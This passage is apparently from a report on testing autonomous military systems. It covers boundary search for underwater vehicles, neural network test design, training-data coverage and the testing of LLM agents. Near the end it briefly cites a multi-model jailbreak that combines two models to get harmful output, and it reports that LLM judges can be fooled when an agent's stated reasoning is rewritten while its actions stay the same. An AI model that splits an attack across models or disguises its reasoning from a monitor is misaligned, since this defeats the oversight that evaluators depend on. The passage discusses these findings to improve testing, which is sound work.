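In a more realistic trial, Mullins simulated an underwater vehicle that had many more tasks than the earlier vehicle, which faced three square obstacles. It had to follow waypoints, survey three areas in a set order, surface in a transmission area during a fixed time window, and return to a recovery point, while avoiding obstacles and a no-go area. The operating area was 3 kilometres on a side. Engineers at the Navy's test range at Keyport helped choose the 18 factors, which included the starting time, the length of the transmission window and the positions of five obstacles. The starting time mattered because the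 tidal current peaked at 3 metres per second, the vehicle's top speed.

Mullins gave the vehicle imperfect decision software so that all four combinations of mission and safety success would occur reasonably often. The team submitted a million missions chosen by a Sobol sequence and a million chosen by the scaled nearest-neighbour search. After discarding impossible missions, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, it had 850,000 valid results from the Sobol sequence and 883,000 from the search.

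Mullins compared the methods by which outcomes their runs produced and how far the runs were from the nearest mission with a different outcome. He could not measure how much of the true boundaries each method had found, because their locations were unknown. Among the boundary runs, the search lowered the share on the most common boundary by 20% and raised the share on each of the others by at least half. On average, its runs were about 10% closer to a boundary.

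That is a modest gain, and the missions in each pair were less alike than one would expect at a boundary. On the dissertation's scale, a distance of 0.01 equals 27 minutes in the starting time or 457 metres in the position of a small obstacle. With so many factors, even a million missions leave wide gaps between them. The program also set its distance limit as a percentile of the pairs it had found, so it will always report boundary pairs, however far apart the closest missions are.

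Some of the pairs were still informative. In one pair, the vehicle followed the same path in both missions until it reached a long barrier, then got around it in one mission and became stuck in the other. This exposed a known weakness of the navigation method, which steers as if obstacles repelled the vehicle and the goal attracted it. The vehicle can become trapped where these forces balance.

In a stranger pair of missions, the vehicle failed to complete its tasks with a long transmission window but completed them with a shorter one. A tester who assumed that shorter time limits are harder would not have expected this. In both missions the vehicle struggled to pass a barrier before giving up and heading for the transmission area. The shorter window made it give up sooner, which left enough fuel for the remaining tasks. It then became trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, and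 as its fuel ran low, it crossed the no-go area to get home.

### When the same mission ends differently each time

These trials used a simulator that always returned the same result for the same mission. At sea, currents vary and a submerged vehicle's estimate of its position gradually becomes less accurate. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) added both effects to the simulator and ran 40,000 missions ten times each. Five factors varied between missions: the starting time, and the latitude and longitude of one obstacle and one no-go area.

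The vehicle could detect the obstacle with its sonar, but it had to rely on its estimated position to avoid the no-go area. Its software made no allowance for error in that estimate. The boundary between success and failure became a region in which either could happen. In three runs of the same mission, the vehicle took much the same route each time, but it completed everything in the first, missed a survey area in the second and crossed the no-go area in the third.

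The team tested how wide this band can become before the search stops working, using artificial functions with the same kind of noise. The chance of a misleading result is one half at the true boundary and falls with distance. The nearest-neighbour search beat a Sobol sequence when the band was narrow, but gradually lost its advantage as the band widened. When the band's standard deviation reached 0.35 (about a third of each factor's range, if the factors run from 0 to 1), outcomes overlapped almost everywhere. With no pattern left to follow, the search spread its runs as evenly as the Sobol sequence did. This failure is fairly harmless, since testers still get an ordinary space-filling sample.

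Failures that can happen anywhere are harder to handle. In a separate trial in the dissertation, the function returned wrong outcomes at random across the whole space. The search's performance dropped steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10%, though it remained better than even sampling. One odd failure among five neighbours gives a disagreement of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for an even split at a real boundary, so the program wastes runs on it. Repeating the odd mission a few times would often show whether the failure was random, but would leave fewer runs for the rest of the space.

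Noise also affects how results are sorted into boundaries. As the simulated navigation drift rose from 0 to 1 metre per second, the vehicle missed its waypoints more often, and then hit obstacles and no-go areas more often. The lines of boundary runs widened and scattered until the program classed the entire factor space as boundary. This classification was accurate, because the outcome was uncertain everywhere, but it was no use for choosing tests.

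Mullins and colleagues fixed this by grouping missions according to continuous measures, such as the vehicle's closest distance to the waypoint and to the recovery point. Suppose the vehicle has to pass within 15 metres of a waypoint, and drift scatters its closest approach by 30 metres. Success then depends mostly on luck. But if the vehicle decides to turn back early, it stays perhaps 800 metres away, far more than drift can explain. Grouping by distance therefore separates missions in which the vehicle made a different decision from those in which it missed the waypoint because of drift.

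The repaired boundaries stayed in the same places even when the drift was so bad that the vehicle consistently missed its target. To check them, the team trained a decision tree to tell the two sides of each boundary apart. The tree's error on the pass/fail boundaries grew with drift until the tree did no better than chance, while its error on the continuous ones stayed constant.

One mission in the dissertation shows why this matters. The vehicle had an even chance of getting home or hitting an obstacle on the way, depending on when it turned back. The cause was the tidal current, which was strongest between two and three in the morning, when the vehicle calculated that it lacked the fuel to go on. The vehicle's closest distance to the survey area jumped here, but the mission's pass/fail score varied less than in many other places, so a search based on that score would not have singled it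 out.

Stable boundaries of this kind show where the software's decision changes, which an engineer needs to know to debug it. Pass/fail scores still matter because a commander also needs to know whether the vehicle misses its target.

### How the choice of scores shapes the map

The program can find a boundary only in something it scores. If no score records the vehicle's noise, an abrupt increase in noise will not appear on any map. Boundaries also depend on the thresholds testers set. If they change the required waypoint distance from 15 metres to 30, the boundary between success and failure moves even though the vehicle behaves the same. With RAPT, testers therefore do not have to design a function to guide the search, but they still have to decide what counts as a different outcome.

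Adding more scores helps only up to a point, because the program has to divide its runs among all the boundaries between performance modes. Four modes can have six boundaries. Five pass/fail scores allow 32 modes and up to 496 boundaries. Mullins and colleagues recommend searching with a few scores and saving the rest for analysis afterwards.

The score tree speeds up that analysis. The program groups missions by the scores at the top of the tree, then splits each group by the scores one level down, and so on. Each step takes less time because the groups are smaller. For a tree with 66 measurements at its lowest level, this took about 20 seconds, while handling all 66 at once took about two hours. An engineer can then ask for the boundaries of any one measurement, such as collisions with a particular obstacle.

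### Other searches for failures and boundaries

DoD lists automated outlier search and boundary testing among its methods for planning tests of autonomous systems. RAPT is one tool of this kind, and NASA's Ames Research Center developed another, MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems). *MARGInS* (Davies, Pressburger and colleagues, 2014) traces the tool partly to the Constellation and Orion spaceflight programmes, where engineers wanted to know how close a complex system was to failure and where further study would reduce uncertainty most.

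RAPT represents a boundary by pairs of missions that fall on opposite sides of it, while MARGInS can describe a boundary with an equation. NASA applied MARGInS to ACAS X, the planned successor to the TCAS collision-warning system, and expressed some of ACAS X's safety boundaries as simple geometric shapes, one of which can be written as a short formula. Engineers can compare a formula with the design or build it into a monitor that warns when an aircraft approaches the unsafe side.

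Assuming a shape for the boundary can also save runs. A straight line between safe and unsafe conditions has only two unknowns, so a few well-placed runs can locate it. *A framework for the analysis of adaptive systems using bayesian statistics* (2020) combines such fitted shapes with adaptive sampling to limit the number of tests, and demonstrates the method on a NASA adaptive flight control system. But a simple shape will mislead if the real boundary is ragged. Three obstacles, a tide and a fuel limit could easily produce a boundary with many folds, which pairs of missions can follow, whereas an equation would smooth them over.

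*Adaptive stress testing* has the narrower aim of finding the most likely way for a system to fail. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision avoidance. The search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error, at each moment of a run instead of choosing the conditions at the start. It receives a reward for causing a failure with disturbances that are as ordinary as possible.

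Suppose the current would drive the underwater vehicle into an obstacle with either one push four standard deviations from the mean or three consecutive pushes of 1.5 standard deviations each. If the pushes are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood of a sequence is proportional to exp(−½Σz²), where z is the size of each push in standard deviations. This gives exp(−8) for the single push and exp(−3.375) for the three smaller ones, so an adaptive stress test would report the three smaller pushes, which are about 100 times as likely.

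This method handles the timing and order of events directly, while RAPT can vary them only if testers turn them into factors. It also ranks failures by how plausible they are, whereas RAPT treats a boundary in very unlikely conditions like any other. However, this method needs a believable probability for each disturbance. Engineers can estimate one for gusts, but not for an enemy who chooses when to jam. The method also doesn't detect changes from one kind of success to another. The likelihood of one failing sequence is not the probability of failure, because many slightly different sequences may fail in the same way.

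Civilian researchers have used boundary runs to improve software as well as to test it. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) presents GenBo, which takes moments from successful simulated drives and alters the car's position, speed and direction until its neural network starts to misbehave. Retraining the network on these borderline cases raised its success rate on separate tracks to up to three times the original rate. This is a strong reason to find boundaries early, while engineers can still change the system. After they change it, the earlier map of its boundaries no longer applies.

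### When the simulator puts the boundary in the wrong place

Adaptive search finds the performance boundaries of the simulated vehicle. A small simulator error that barely changes the average result may still move a boundary a long way.

The real vehicle with 150 metres of range to spare on a trip of about 4 kilometres turns back whenever it meets both obstacles, because each adds 100 metres. If the simulator overstates the battery's range by 2%, the simulated vehicle has about 233 metres to spare and completes every such mission. RAPT would then find no boundary between one obstacle and two, and would list all the two-obstacle missions as safe even though the real vehicle turns back in them. If it did find a boundary further out, two sea trials, one on each side, could both end in failure.

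In a simulator, two nearly identical missions on either side of a performance boundary give the clearest clue to what changed the outcome, but a live test needs a wider gap between them. At sea, the missions must differ by more than the error in the simulator and in the vehicle's navigation, or chance will decide which side of the boundary each trial falls on. When Mullins prepared missions for a field trial at Keyport, he therefore looked for pairs that straddled a boundary but were not too close together.

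For software that cannot run faster than real time, Mullins trained a neural network on the vehicle's observable behaviour to imitate its decisions, then searched for boundaries using the network. The boundaries found this way closely matched those of the original software. But the network was least reliable near the boundaries, where the search spends most of its runs, so testers would still have to repeat the missions they care about with the original software.

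Including the vehicle's inner workings in the search makes the space even larger. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) look for combinations of outside conditions and machine-learning errors that lead to danger. They find the combined space too large even for conventional genetic algorithms, which evolve new test cases from the most promising earlier ones. Their method instead evolves scenarios and component behaviour as two separate populations and evaluates them together.

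### Why boundary runs do not give a failure rate

Because the search favours missions whose outcome is uncertain, the share of its runs that fail is almost useless for estimating how often the vehicle fails in service. In the simulated mission with 18 factors, the search and the Sobol sample used the same vehicle, software and factor ranges, but their mix of outcomes differed because the search ran fewer missions of the most common type. Even the Sobol sample would give the true rate only if every starting time and obstacle position were equally likely in service.

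Testers can correct for this by weighting the results by expected use, as with the cat-and-dog program. Suppose a search makes 1,000 runs with these invented results:

| Region of the factor space | Share of missions in service | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside the safe region | 95% | 350 | 0 |
| Near a boundary | 4% | 600 | 300 |
| Well inside the failure region | 1% | 50 | 50 |

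Of the 1,000 runs, 350 (35%) failed. Weighting each region's failure rate by its share of real missions gives 0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, or 3%.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as the evidence from the safe region, which the search sampled lightly. If 0.85% of missions there actually fail, the overall failure rate would be 3.8% instead of 3%, but there is still a 5% chance that 350 runs in that region would include no failures. To narrow that margin, testers need more runs in the safe region.

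The weighting also assumes that the runs in each region are typical of it, but RAPT picks the highest-rated candidates in every region and, near a boundary, concentrates them where outcomes disagree most. An even sample of the same region might fail 30% of the time instead of 50%, which would lower the overall rate to 2.2%. Standard formulas for reweighting a biased sample use each run's probability of being chosen, which RAPT does not provide because it always takes the highest-rated candidates.

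A safer approach is to use the finished map only to draw the regions, then make fresh random runs within each region and weight those results. The search still shows which regions need the most runs. But testers have to set aside part of their budget for the random runs at the start. The resulting rate applies only to the simulated vehicle until live tests confirm it.

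## Neural networks and the assumptions of test design

Most of the vehicles in the search trials followed rules written by people. A *neural network* instead passes an input, such as a picture, through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Designed experiments rely on the assumptions that few factors matter, that interactions among three or more factors are small, that the response changes smoothly, that the system stays the same and that runs do not influence one another. Training does not guarantee any of these, so testers have to check each assumption for the network they are testing.

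### A failure between two tested levels

Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail unnoticed. Suppose the driverless truck's camera network was trained to recognise people from photographs taken on an early shift and a midday shift. Many of the photographs were taken with the sun about 10° or 60° above the horizon, and few with it in between. The testers, who don't know this, make 20 runs at each of those two heights, and the truck recognises the dummy in 19 of 20 at each. (These results are invented.) The estimated effect of sun height is zero, and a straight line through the results predicts 95% recognition at every height.

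Now suppose that recognition falls to 40% somewhere between the two heights. Whether another design catches the drop depends on how wide the bad region is:

| Design | Recognition drops from 25° to 45° | Recognition drops from 22° to 33° |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 40 runs | No run in the bad region | No run in the bad region |
| Two levels plus five runs at 35° | Five runs in the bad region | No run in the bad region |
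| Latin hypercube, 40 runs | 16 runs in the bad region | 8 runs in the bad region |

The five middle runs are a quick check for a drop in recognition at 35°. Two or more of them would fail only 2% of the time if the recognition rate there were 95%, but 91% of the time if it were 40%. Response-surface designs include a middle level for the same reason. A single middle level cannot detect a narrower drop to one side of it, but the Latin hypercube puts eight of its 40 runs in the range of that drop and should produce about five failures close together.

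A covering array with only these two levels would miss both drops. An adaptive search could trace the edges of a bad region once it found one, but ten random starting runs have a 24% chance of showing no failure in the narrower one.

Even the Latin hypercube works less well when the failure depends on more conditions. If the network fails only when the ground is also wet and the person stands on the left of the picture, and each condition holds in half the runs, only about two of the eight runs will meet both. In the extreme case, no spacing between test points is fine enough to catch the failure reliably. Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, cite the well-known finding that two almost identical inputs can give a network dramatically different outputs. An ordinary sample of conditions will rarely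 include such a pair unless testers search for one.

### Thousands of pixels and a handful of factors

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which form 306,936 pairs. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 20 billion pairs of values to cover. Hardly any of these are meaningful, since nobody expects a fault to depend on a dark pixel in a corner and a pale one near the middle.

Testers instead control a few named factors, such as lighting, background and sensor. This works because each factor changes thousands of pixels together, in patterns that the network may have learned to use. Dusk darkens the whole picture and lengthens the shadows, and a different camera changes the blur and colour everywhere. Lanus and Freeman therefore use metadata, the recorded facts about how and where a picture was taken, as a proxy for the picture's features.

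An image classifier can rely more on the background than on the object. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), a talk about the speakers' work at Virginia Tech, describes a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves. It had learned to detect snow, because its training pictures lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. A tester would find this with four sets of pictures, one for each combination of animal and background, without knowing anything about the pixels.

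The details that testers don't control act as noise. Testers need many different pictures at each setting to average over them. Running the same picture again usually adds no information, as with a deterministic simulator.

The Virginia Tech satellite experiment, which trained new models with one combination of conditions left out, gives some evidence on whether only a few of the named factors matter. At the ordinary 5% threshold, four of its five factors affected the share of aircraft that the models found, which is evidence against a few factors dominating. The p-values given in the talk are 0.0007 for landscape, 0.0011 for hour of day, 0.024 for image resolution and 0.038 for season. With five factors to test, however, a cautious analyst would require a value below 0.01, and only landscape and hour of day meet that. The control models, which had seen the combinations in training, showed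 no significant difference in the same comparison (p = 0.90), so the drop in aircraft found came from the missing data and not from harder pictures.

### Interactions, scatter and dependent runs

Neural networks are built to learn combinations of features. A task in which one feature predicts the answer generally does not need AI, as Lanus and Freeman point out, so there is little reason to expect interactions to stop at two factors. Testers can often avoid this assumption by testing every combination on recorded pictures. Five two-level factors have 32 combinations, and a computer can quickly process 100 pictures of each, or 3,200 in total. This full factorial measures every interaction among the five factors. Live trials, in which the truck has to drive, are still too expensive for a full factorial, so they still rely on the two-factor assumption.

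The assumption that runs are independent is a bigger problem than it seems. A truck that records 1,000 frames on ten drives has not run 1,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames show the same person in the same light. If the correlation between results from the same drive is 0.2, the 1,000 frames carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Ignoring this produces confidence intervals less than a quarter of the correct width. As with the day and night sessions, the remedy is to treat the drive as the unit and make more drives instead of longer ones.

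### Comparing training data with the conditions of use

The hole in the truck's training pictures would have been visible before any test if somebody had counted the conditions in them. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for doing so, in joint work by Virginia Tech and NIST. Let S be the set of pairs of conditions that appear in the training data, and T the set of pairs that appear in use. The *set difference coverage* is

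(number of pairs in T but not in S) / (number of pairs in T)

It is 0 if the network has seen every pair that it will meet, and 1 if it has seen none.

Suppose the truck's training pictures show a desert on a clear day, a forest on a dusty day and a forest on a clear night. These contain nine pairs of conditions. In service, the truck meets a desert on a dusty night and a forest on a clear day, which contain six pairs. Three of the six (night with dust, night with desert, and dust with desert) are absent from the training pictures, so the measure is 3/6, or 0.5. Reversing the two sets gives 6/9, or 0.67, because six of the nine training pairs do not occur in service.

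The researchers applied the measure to satellite pictures of California, in which a network had to detect whether a picture contained an aircraft. A network trained on 21,151 pictures from the south of the state lost accuracy on pictures from the north, but a network trained on the smaller set of 10,849 northern pictures lost none on the southern ones. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues call this result surprising in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. A possible explanation is that the northern pictures contained 98% of the pairs of conditions in the southern ones, while the southern pictures contained only 88% of the pairs in the northern ones.

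Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues conclude that the measure could have predicted the drop. It did indicate the right direction, but for only one pair of places, and an uninformative measure would have had an even chance of doing the same.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) describe a larger experiment in an earlier paper also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each picture by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its position on a map with 25 regions. A second network produced the map by compressing each picture to a few numbers, so that similar pictures lay close together.

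| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from the rotated pictures | Rotated pictures' pairs absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the third column rises, but it does not follow the last column. That column is 7% at rotations of 15°, 60° and 75°, where accuracy is 95%, 27% and 20%. A tester would naturally use the last column, since it counts what the network will meet and has never seen. The California result depended on this direction of comparison, so the two experiments do not support the same rule.

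The correlation in the third column also disappeared when the team left out the map. The other three factors barely change when an image is rotated, so the team had added the map to have one that does. A tester who doesn't know what will go wrong in service can't count on having included a factor that changes with it.

Comparing pictures at the same angle is more convincing. At 45°, the network got 49% of the pictures right if training had included all their pairs, and 18% if at least one pair was new. At 15°, the figures were 96% and 81%. Pictures with new pairs are therefore harder, and testers can use them to build a difficult test set. But the network can also fail on pictures with no new pairs. At 90°, it misread 79% of the 6,848 pictures of this kind.

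Li and colleagues had found no link between a network's errors on natural inputs and *structural coverage*, which measures how much of the network's internal layers a test exercises. Cody and colleagues also present their result as a rebuttal of this finding, arguing that the data are the network's first layer. But Cody and colleagues measured four named factors, whereas the network received pixels, so Li and colleagues' criticism of structural coverage stands.

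Coverage can also guide the choice of new training data, with mixed results. Lanus and Freeman report that adding a few northern pictures with pairs missing from the training data helped a California network more than adding the same number at random. With the digits, further training on only the pictures with new pairs brought no improvement, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample lowered accuracy. Taking pictures from the same regions of the map, whether or not their own pairs were new, worked better. A network seems to learn more from unusual cases when it is also trained on their ordinary neighbours. Later work found that the value of these measures depends heavily on the dataset. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) tries to improve them with metric learning, which trains a model to judge how similar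 two examples are.

The method still has two practical limits. First, the measure counts a pair as covered whether it appears in one training picture or ten thousand, although a network learns little from one. Kuhn and colleagues at NIST have since defined versions that count frequency. Second, somebody has to supply a description of the training data, even though the method does not require access to the network, which a government may buy without the rights to inspect it. The Pentagon's test office has paid for research on both problems. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) describes work on adequate training data and on testing AI whose algorithms the testers do not know.

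### Experiments on the training data

A developer can go further and vary the training data. Each run then consists of training a network from scratch and measuring its performance.

Lian and colleagues used this approach to study *class imbalance*, in which some kinds of example greatly outnumber others. The classes' shares must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. Chemists face the same problem when they blend ingredients, so the team borrowed their solution, the *mixture design*. For three classes, the team chose seven mixes: equal thirds, three mixes with two large classes, and three in which one class made up 98%. They tested each mix on two datasets with two algorithms, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. This gave 28 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. The data came from gene activity in single cells, so the results don't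 show how weapons would perform, but the method can be applied directly to testing them.

The score was the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the classes. It is the chance that the algorithm ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a test set with equal classes, the team's fitted equation gives these scores, averaged over the two datasets:

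| Training mix | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 98% class 1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 98% class 2 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 98% class 3 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Balanced training sets usually gave better results, but the neural network did as well when class 3 made up 98% of the training set as when the three classes were equal. XGBoost scored higher on average, but scored lower than the neural network when class 3 dominated. A comparison on one training set would not have shown this interaction. The design is also flawed because the two algorithms received different inputs. The neural network received a full table of numbers for each example, while XGBoost received only the table's row sums, column sums and one other total, so the difference in their results could come from the algorithms or from the inputs.

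The make-up of the test set also affected the score. By the same calculation, a neural network trained on data that is 98% class 3 scores 0.91 if the test set has the same imbalance, 0.81 if the classes are equal and 0.72 if the imbalance is reversed. A developer who splits one collection of data into training and test sets always gets the 0.91. An enemy who fields more of an unfamiliar vehicle could push the score towards 0.72.

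Experimenters can also treat wrong labels as a factor by corrupting a known share of the labels. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), a review, lists noise and imbalance in the training set as causes of lower accuracy. In *Do-AIQ*, Lian, Choi and colleagues (2022) examined an algorithm meant to find wrong labels, including those planted by an attacker. They varied the share of wrong labels, the class balance, the type of data and the algorithm's own settings. Because many of these factors are continuous and some combinations are impossible, they used a space-filling design and fitted a Gaussian process to the results, as an analyst would for a slow simulator.

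Mistakes in the test labels can create an apparent effect where none exists. If the people who label the truck's pictures make errors in 2% of clear daytime scenes and 12% of dusty night scenes, a perfect network will appear ten percentage points less accurate in the dusty night scenes.

### Retesting after an update

Developers change neural networks often, and after each change testers must decide which earlier results still hold. In conventional software, a test that passed will normally pass again if the code is the same, and engineers can trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a network, however, may alter every weight. Training on new images of dusty nights could improve recognition in those conditions and reduce it at noon, and no engineer could predict that by reading the code.

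If only the truck's camera network is new, the truck's measured braking distance still holds, and so do the tests of its hand-written route planner, as long as the new network gives the planner the same kind of information. The list of factors and the validated parts of the simulator remain useful. The old recognition rates and map of performance boundaries no longer hold, and at best they suggest where to look first.

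Lanus and colleagues, in their framework for networks of autonomous systems, tell testers to repeat the relevant earlier tests after an update and add new ones for whatever changed. For a retrained network, "relevant" is hard to define, so a sensible set of repeat runs would mix four kinds:

- conditions in which the old version failed
- settings near the old performance boundaries
- combinations that became more or less common in the training data
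- a random sample from the whole operational envelope.

Busy teams will want to drop the random sample, but it is the only sample that can reveal damage nobody expected. If 300 randomly sampled runs include no failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Rerunning only the old failures makes the update look better than it is. If the truck fails by chance in 30% of its runs on dusty nights, 70% of those failed runs will succeed on a second attempt even if the new software is identical to the old.

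Recorded pictures allow a more precise comparison because both versions can process the same ones. Suppose the old network gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right and the new one gets 915, correcting 45 of the old mistakes and making 30 new ones. The standard error of the gain is √(45 + 30) = 8.7 pictures, compared with 13 if the team had used different pictures for each version. The gain of 15 could still be luck. The 30 new mistakes are also worth examining, because if 20 of them show people at noon, the update has made the network worse on such pictures.

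The pictures lose their value as a test once the developers have trained on them, just as live runs do once a team has used them to correct a simulator.

### Agents built on language models

A camera network stays fixed between updates, but an *agent* built on a language model (a network trained mainly on text) stores what it learns. It also plans its own steps, calls other programs and may hand tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the US defence department announced Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing" of it.

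Richard and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether existing methods could deliver on promises like that. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices take for granted, and found eight assumptions that agents strain:

| What the practices assume | How an agent strains it |
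|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent | Similar requests can lead to different chains of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult as it runs |
| The connected tools and systems are known | Tools and further agents can join after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early differences grow, and memory links one trial to the next |
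| Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour while the version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent sets and reorders its own subgoals |
| Tested parts predict the whole | Agents write one another's inputs |
| An operator can supervise | The agent may act too fast or too obscurely |

The fourth row is the most damaging to test statistics. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task without error in 67% of attempts, if the errors are independent. At 97% per step, the figure falls to 54%. A change too small to notice in one step can therefore have a large effect on the mission. Memory also makes missions dependent on one another. If the correlation between each mission and the next is 0.5, 30 successive missions provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

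Wiping the agent's memory before each run restores independence, but after a month a headquarters will be using an agent with a month of accumulated memory. A tester could instead make memory age a factor, with agents that are fresh, a week old and a month old. Because memories take time to build, this would be a split-plot design, and the team would need several separately built memories of each age. Richard and colleagues describe related ideas, such as changing single items in memory while everything else stays fixed, or running a frozen copy of the approved system on a sample of live inputs to see how far the fielded system has drifted. They find that current practice calls for retesting when a new version appears but has no method for a system that has changed without a new version.

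The problem in the second row is less serious than it looks. Suppose testers cut off a radar feed in half the runs, and the agent responds by consulting patrol aircraft. The results then mix the loss of the radar with the change of sources, which is the concern Richard and colleagues raise. But if the testers assigned the cut at random, the average difference still measures how losing the radar affects this agent, including its reaction, which is usually what a commander wants to know. An engineer who wants to separate the two effects can run the agent again with its sources held fixed.

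### Adapting the old methods or replacing them

Lanus and Freeman hold that test methods for complex software typically apply to AI as well, with allowances for larger samples and unwritten requirements. Their best evidence is the satellite experiment, which used an ordinary experimental design with proper controls to identify which conditions affected a network whose workings nobody could interpret. The mixture experiment also supports their view. Both experiments studied fixed classifiers, for which testers can add factor levels, use new images and count drives instead of frames.

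The case for replacement is strongest for teams of agents. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained harmful output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Testers who examined each model separately would have passed both. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2026 review by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, in which seven of ten recent schemes for coordinating agents reported benefits smaller than the variation between runs. Testers can use covering arrays to limit the number of tests when they vary a team's structure, though the interaction rule is as unproven for teams of agents as for other autonomous systems.

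The developers of the seven schemes had too few runs, a familiar problem that they could have found with a power calculation from the 1960s. Detecting an improvement in success from 75% to 80%, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 1,100 runs of each version. The claim that agents break the old assumptions is also largely inferred from how agents are built. Richard and colleagues say that they did not test the strain on those assumptions, only inferred it, and that classified programmes may already have answers.

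The classical methods do lack a way to score the runs. An agent can reach an answer that looks right through unsafe or invalid steps. Reading every record by hand is too slow, so developers use a second language model as a judge. In research that Richard and colleagues cite, no judge did well on every type of task, and rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90%. Until testers can check such a judge against human scores, even a well-chosen set of runs will give precise estimates based on scores that may be wrong.

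## Testing against opponents that adapt

Unlike the weather, an enemy watches the vehicle, learns what stops it and does more of that. Suppose one kind of debris always permanently stops the driverless truck, and that debris lies on one track in fifty. Testers who sample ordinary tracks will measure a failure rate of 2%. An enemy who sees a single truck stop can drop the same debris on every track, raising the rate to 100% although the truck has not changed. Weighting the results by expected use can't correct the estimate, because the weights depend on what the enemy has learned.

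### Average score and worst case

Let S(π, c) be the probability that a system with decision software π succeeds under condition c. Over a fixed set of conditions, testers estimate an average:

average = Σ p(c) × S(π, c)

Here p(c) is the share of missions in which condition c occurs. Against an opponent, the corresponding figure is

worst case = min S(π, σ), taken over every strategy σ open to the enemy

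The second formula contains no probabilities because the enemy picks σ after learning how the system behaves. Game theorists call the formula's value the *security level*, which is the score a player can count on whatever the other side does (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025, *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*).

The two figures can rank systems differently. Suppose an army has two versions of the truck's software and tests both against four enemy tactics (the success rates are invented):

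| Enemy tactic | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 98% | 80% |
| Jammed navigation | 92% | 75% |
| Smoke | 90% | 70% |
| Decoy obstacles | 20% | 63% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **72%** |
| **Minimum** | **20%** | **63%** |

When each enemy tactic gets the same number of runs, version A scores three points higher than version B. But an enemy who can choose will use decoys, and version A will then get through one time in five. Version B becomes the better choice once decoys appear in more than 30% of missions, if the other three tactics share the rest equally.

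Choosing by the minimum isn't always right either. Against an enemy without decoys, version A is better on both measures, and an army that buys version B gives up about 18 points on all its other missions. A commander needs the whole table and a judgement about which tactics the enemy can use.

Chance also tends to make the lowest measured success rate lower than the true one. If a truck succeeds 75% of the time against each of ten tactics, and testers run each tactic ten times, there is a 56% chance that the truck will succeed in half or fewer of its runs against at least one tactic. Testers should therefore rerun the tactic with the lowest success rate and estimate its effect from the new runs alone.

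### Scripted threats, red teams and searched opponents

Testers can get an opponent from three places: a list of threats, a team of people, or a computer search.

| Opponent | What testers can repeat | What they can measure | Where the results apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats set as factor levels | Every run | The effect of each threat, with its uncertainty | The listed threats, used as scripted |
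| Human red team in free play | The starting conditions but not the play | The outcomes of a few games, and the players' reasons | Enemies with similar skill, equipment and knowledge |
| Opponents found by search or learning | Every game, once the opponent stops learning | Success rates over thousands of games, and the effort the search took | This version of the system, in this simulator |

A scripted threat fits easily into a designed experiment, but it doesn't react, and developers can tune a system to beat it. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) reports that its best air-combat program eliminated the opponent in 95% of easy simulated fights and 77% of hard ones. The opponents were the same in training and evaluation, so these rates measure how well the program had learned to beat those particular opponents.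 The list of threats is also partly guesswork. DoD warns that adversary nations conceal data and mislead American observers about their plans and tactics.

A *red team* is a group of people who play the enemy and try to win. Its members can think of tactics that no planner listed, but their games produce poor statistical data. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to control for, their physical and mental states vary from day to day, and games push people towards action. Allowing for these effects would take more games than even a well-funded programme can hold.

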